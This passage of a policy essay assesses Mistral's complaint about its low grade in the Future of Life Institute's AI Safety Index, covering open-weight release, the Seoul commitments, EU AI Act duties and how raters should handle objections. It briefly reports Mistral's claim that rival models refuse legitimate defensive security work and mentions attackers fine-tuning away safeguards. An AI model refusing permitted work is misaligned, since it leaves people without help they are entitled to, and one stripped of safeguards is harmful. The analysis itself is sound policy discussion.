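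| How does the developer learn of misuse? | Monitoring of its own service | Monitoring tools for customers and a way for them to report problems |
| What happens after someone finds a serious flaw? | Rollback | Release in stages, warnings to users and a corrected version |

Meta's safety framework already works somewhat like this. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Meta requires its safeguards to withstand the attacks that are realistic for each kind of release. For a closed model, these are skilled attempts to misuse it through Meta's servers, while for an open-weight model they include further training by the attacker. Since Meta covers both kinds of release in a single framework, a rater should be able to do so too.

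The answers are hard to compare because a B for monitoring a service and a B for supplying monitoring tools might represent very different levels of safety. The institute could reduce this problem by grading how much danger remains instead of how hard the company tried. An open-weight developer would then sometimes get a lower grade than an equally diligent closed one, because it can do less after release. That would be fair if its model was more dangerous, and an open-weight developer with a weak model could still get a good grade.

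The institute would also have to grade each model separately, then combine those grades into one for the company. OpenAI would then get credit for its work on gpt-oss, and xAI would lose marks for publishing weights without tamper-resistant safeguards. Mistral's grade would barely change at first, because the company has published so little of the evidence that either an open-weight or a closed developer would need.

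The strongest practical objection is cost, since few small developers could afford to imitate an attacker who has a million dollars' worth of computing. CFG proposes tiers that require developers to demonstrate more safety before publishing more capable models. A model well behind what people can already download might need only a short set of capability tests, while one close to the frontier would need tests like OpenAI's. CFG also wants government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and testing methods, so that each company wouldn't have to invent its own.

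## How to weigh an objection from a graded company

Mistral would gain from a more lenient rating, so readers have reason to be suspicious of its complaint about the Index and to check it, but not to dismiss it. A company with a bad grade has a strong incentive to look for mistakes in it, and knows things about its own work that reviewers don't, so it may find errors they missed.

Because companies have an interest in disputing bad grades, readers learn very little from the mere fact that one objects. Suppose a company would complain about an unfair F nine times out of ten and about a fair F eight times out of ten. If a reader initially thought the grade equally likely to be fair or unfair, a complaint should raise their estimate of the chance that it was unfair from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. Almost all of the evidence has to come from the content of the complaint.

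The rater's replies need checking too, because the Future of Life Institute would presumably defend its method whether or not the method was fair. It wants people to trust its ranking, and a well-known European company in last place helps the ranking get noticed. The institute lists Mistral's result among its key findings under the label "European dissonance". Max Tegmark's remark that the institute contacted Mistral many times is a good answer to anyone who thinks Mistral never had a chance to take part, but it doesn't show whether the indicators suit open-weight models. His other point, that DeepSeek and xAI scored about the same although only one of them is open, is relevant to that question, but a single pair of companies can't rule out a small penalty for openness.

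### Five questions to ask

Readers can ask the following about any objection, whoever makes it.

1. Does it name particular indicators? If so, anyone can look up the evidence and see whether the company is right. A company with a weak case has good reason to stay vague, because readers can catch a false claim about a named indicator.
2. Would meeting it change the grade? A company can be right about a flaw that accounts for only a small part of its low score. The rater should then fix the flaw, but readers have little reason to think better of the company.
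3. Is it consistent with standards the company has accepted elsewhere? A company that has promised to do something has conceded that it is a reasonable thing to ask of a company like itself. It may have changed its mind since, but then it should explain why.
4. Does the company offer another way to be judged? Some companies object to a particular test and others would object to any test. A company in the first group can usually describe a test it would accept.
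5. Did the company raise it when the rater could still act on it? Before the grades come out, a company doesn't know whether a flaw will help or hurt it. Afterwards it has a motive to find fault with a method it might have praised if it had come first.

A company can do badly on several of these and still be right. They only help readers decide how carefully to check an objection and how much it should change their opinion.

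### What Mistral promised in Seoul

Mistral did not name any specific indicators. Its complaint about open models applies most obviously to the fine-tuning indicator and is valid there, but publishing the weights probably lowered its overall score by less than a tenth of a point. Answering the questionnaire could hardly have raised its grade above a D.

Mistral's objection looks weakest when compared with the company's own promises. In May 2024 it was one of 16 organisations that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme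 case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

The text does not exempt open-weight developers, but it does accommodate them in some ways. Companies have to protect only "unreleased" weights, so they can publish weights without breaking the promise. Thresholds can reflect the deployment context, and Mistral could have written a framework that took its customers' own controls into account. But a company also has to assess the risks of "foreseeable use and misuse", which for a downloadable model surely includes someone removing the safeguards.

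Many of the Index's indicators cover the same ground as these promises.

| What the signatories promised | Matching indicators in the Index |
|---|---|
| To publish a safety framework with thresholds, safeguards and assigned responsibilities | All four in Safety Frameworks |
| To test for severe risks, using their own staff and outsiders | Dangerous capability evaluations; outside testing before release |
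| To give outsiders incentives to find and report flaws | Bug bounties |
| To help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Watermarking, in part |

If the indicators within each domain count equally, the seven in the first three rows make up a quarter of the overall score, and the fine-tuning indicator makes up less than 2 per cent. Mistral is objecting to a framework that consists in large part of work it had already agreed to do. It probably even gained from agreeing, since its only grade above an F was for Information Sharing, which includes one indicator on the Seoul commitments and another on the EU's Code of Practice.

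Mistral could argue that the commitments did not require it to publish a framework. They apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories defined as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and a company a little behind the leaders could say that it had no such model. But G42, which was hardly ahead of Mistral, published a framework. Mistral's own advertising also weakens this argument. When it launched Large 4 in October 2026, Mistral said that the model ranked among the top five in the world on an independent cybersecurity index. It also reported the highest score of any model, 82 per cent, on a test of reproducing and then patching a real software flaw.

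If Mistral came to think that such frameworks don't suit open models, the Seoul text lets it change its approach, but Mistral and the other signatories promised to tell the public and give their reasons. The commitments are voluntary, so nobody can enforce them.

### What European law requires of Mistral

Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to a company profile, europe-alternatives.pages.dev's *Mistral AI*. The Code is also voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. A developer can follow the Code or show in some other way that it complies with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. (The Future of Life Institute runs that website.) The Act's rules cover new models released from 2 August 2025, including Mistral Large 3 and Large 4. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able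 to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026).

The EU's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* exempts models under a free and open-source licence from its chapter on transparency, though not from the one on copyright. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", and the chapter on safety and security then applies whether the model is open or closed. The EU therefore accepts part of Mistral's argument for weaker models but rejects it for the strongest.

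The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips. If each chip performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is plausible for that hardware, together they would perform 3.8 × 10¹⁸ a second and pass the threshold in about a month. Large 4 may well exceed the threshold, but the estimate depends on how long and how efficiently Mistral trained it.

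A developer above the threshold that follows the Code must always manage four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also write a safety framework and a report on each model. These go to the EU's AI Office, as the speaker explains in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, so Mistral may have a framework that only the regulator has seen. That would be a strong and specific objection to its F for Safety Frameworks, and Mistral could make it in one sentence. But an unpublished framework still wouldn't satisfy the Seoul promise to publish one.

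### What Mistral has done since July

Mistral appears not to have published a framework since the Index came out, or added to its July statements about it. But it has said much more about safety, and some of this amounts to offering another way to be judged.

Mistral launched Large 4 as a preview on its own servers on 6 October and held back the weights until later that month. In the meantime, it said, cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities would attack a version with less moderation and greater hacking ability. Staged release and adversarial testing of this kind suit an open-weight developer, and the Index could credit them under Risk Assessment. Reviewers would want to know who the testers were, what they found and whether they could have delayed the release.

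They should also ask which version the testers had. Mistral kept training the model for another three weeks, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28 to 41 per cent between the preview and the release. At least some of the testing was presumably done on a weaker model than the one people can now download, and Mistral can't take back copies of the released model once people have them.

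Mistral also reported that Large 4 refused an average of 96.6 per cent of malicious cybersecurity requests from three public benchmarks, against 94 per cent for Kimi K3, 87 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and 51 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Mistral ran the comparison itself and it covers only one kind of harm, so it can't replace the tests on which Large 3 came last. But it shows that Mistral is willing to compare its unmodified models with other companies' on a common test of refusals, at least when the results are in its favour. That makes it harder for Mistral to argue that such tests are unfair to models that customers will adapt.

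Mistral's better argument is about excessive refusal. It says Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on the test of reproducing and patching flaws because they refuse to do it, which leaves people who defend software without help. An index like the one Artificial Analysis launched in December would test this claim more fairly than a count of refusals, because it also counts answers to harmless requests. The Artificial Analysis index combines four public evaluations with a new one on whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. Mistral could ask raters to use it, though the results would not show whether a company had checked for dangerous abilities before release.

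In November, Mistral accepted another common standard when it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing a declaration that promises shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement. A developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so the promise suits open-weight models less well than almost anything in the Index, unless it means a switch that customers operate.

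Mistral objected publicly only after it had come last. It could have raised the objection in April, when the questionnaire went out, because 35 of the 37 indicators were already in the previous edition. It may have complained in private, though Tegmark's account suggests that it didn't. The objection is still in time for the next edition, and the institute invites suggestions from readers at the end of its methodology.

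Mistral's complaint therefore justifies changing one or two indicators and giving the company credit for the tools it provides to customers. But the complaint doesn't explain the F or why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised.

### Companies whose duties come from regulation

The Index could be unfair to Chinese companies for a different reason. American developers have mostly made voluntary pledges and published documents about them, while the Chinese government sets rules for its developers. A rater who looks for pledges will find fewer in China even if the companies are equally careful. AFP, Axios and Reuters report no Chinese company making this objection, but the institute anticipated it and has given reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for the last two editions.

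This objection does much better than Mistral's on most of the five questions. It is easy to tie to particular indicators, since three of the ten in Information Sharing concern a G7 reporting process, the EU's Code and the Seoul commitments. China isn't in the G7, and a company that sells mainly at home has little reason to sign a European code. With equal weights, these three indicators make up a twentieth of the overall score, so full marks on all of them would raise Alibaba Cloud's score by at most 0.20, from 0.87 to 1.07. That would be a D instead of a D-, but still well below Meta's 1.32. The possible effect is larger than that of the fine-tuning indicator on Mistral, and it doesn't include any allowance for the missing safety frameworks.

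An obvious alternative is to judge these companies by whether they obey the rules that apply to them. The institute also dealt with the problem before the grading, when doing so could still affect the grades.

The exception is consistency, where the companies differ. Like Mistral, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) signed the Seoul commitments but has not published a framework, so it can't easily argue that a framework is a foreign custom. That argument is more convincing from Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which were not among the original signatories.

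The summary keeps reviewers from assuming that a company without a pledge has no obligations. A reviewer in California can now see that a Chinese company may label AI-generated content because it has to, even if it has never announced a policy.

But a summary of the rules doesn't show whether a company follows them. The three Chinese companies would have received the same credit for watermarks whether they were careful or careless. Inspections, penalties and companies' filings with regulators would be better evidence, but companies and regulators often don't publish the filings. Raters have the same difficulty with anything Mistral has sent to the AI Office. In both cases, they could ask the company for a redacted copy, or for the regulator's confirmation that it received the filing.

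The summary also left open how much credit a company should get for doing what the law requires. The institute wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership", and one reviewer called Z.ai and its peers' deference to government guidance "complete passivity". The institute also observed that American companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, yet those companies got credit for them. The reviewers may simply have rewarded documents they could read. But if a legal duty makes a Chinese company's actions less impressive, the same standard should apply to American companies.

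Judging by its recommendations, the institute seems to have had little information about each of the three companies. It gives Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek the same three paragraphs, word for word, even though it praises Z.ai's handling of incidents and Alibaba Cloud's two layers of safety teams in the next column. Legal background makes it easier to compare China with America, but comparing Chinese developers with one another requires evidence about each company.

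### Arguing on the rater's terms

The strongest objection to the five questions is that they favour the rater. A company that names an indicator has accepted that safety consists of indicators, and one that calculates the effect on its grade has accepted the grade. Mistral's most interesting claim is that a few companies will end up deciding what is safe for everyone. That claim does badly on both questions because no indicator covers it. A critic who thinks the whole exercise is misguided would always look evasive, and less serious than one with a petty complaint about a single benchmark.

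This is partly right. The questions work best for errors of measurement and worst for disputes about what a rating should include. If a company complains that something is missing, it would be unreasonable to ask which indicator is wrong, and better to ask what evidence the rater should collect instead. For concentration of power, the rater might check whether customers can keep using a model after its developer or a government withdraws it. Mistral would do very well on this measure, but Anthropic's foreign customers found out in June 2026 that they could not keep using a withdrawn model. A rater could refuse to include the measure, but would have to argue that losing access to a model isn't a safety problem.

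No new indicator will satisfy someone who believes that outsiders can't grade safety. The right response to that objection is to ask how much people should rely on ratings at all. The objection is not a reason to raise one company's grade, because it applies equally to the company that came first.

Answering the questions also takes work, and a small company may not have anyone to do it. Readers shouldn't dismiss a good argument because a press statement put it clumsily. Researchers and journalists can find the relevant indicators and do the calculations themselves, and the result is the same whoever does them.

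### What a rater owes the companies it grades

A rater that expects precise objections has to make them possible. At a minimum, it should show each company the evidence before grading, correct factual mistakes, and publish the company's reply beside the grade.

European law already requires something like the first two from credit-rating agencies. An agency must tell a borrower its rating and the main reasons for it at least a full working day before publication, so that the borrower can point out factual errors. An F from the Future of Life Institute won't raise the cost of a loan overnight, as a bad credit rating can, but the same reasoning applies because the rated company can supply corrections with the least effort.

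The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes close to this standard, because it sends every company its draft scores and publishes the reports that companies write. In 2025 the companies' corrections and clarifications raised scores considerably, so a rater that skips this step may publish many mistakes and omissions. Companies that ignore questionnaires may still respond to a draft, as DeepSeek did. Checking a page of claims about itself is much less work for a company than answering 35 questions, and the company has a stronger motive to do it.

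The AI Safety Index gives companies less opportunity to respond. They can answer the questionnaire, but the institute's description of its method doesn't mention showing them the evidence sheets. There was no time to do so, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and sent the sheets to reviewers the same day. The index also doesn't print companies' replies beside their grades. Mistral's objection reached the public as a paraphrase by AFP and three sentences in Axios, which is one reason it is so hard to assess.

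If the companies had seen the sheets earlier, they would probably have caught several errors. Google would have noticed its score of zero for social bias, Mistral might have questioned its 0.14, and Alibaba Cloud could have said whether the answer about restoring an earlier model was its own. The institute could fix this by stopping evidence collection two weeks earlier and sending each company its own entries. Every company would need the same deadline, including those that had not returned the questionnaire.

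Companies would use correction requests to lobby. The institute could limit corrections to matters of fact, ask for a document supporting each one, and publish every request with its decision. Companies would argue about what the facts mean in a separate reply of perhaps 300 words, and the institute would add a short answer. Reviewers would still decide the grades.

Mistral would then have had two weeks to say which entries were wrong and a page to explain why its approach needs a different framework. If it had used neither and told journalists afterwards that the Index didn't suit it, readers could fairly have given that objection very little weight.
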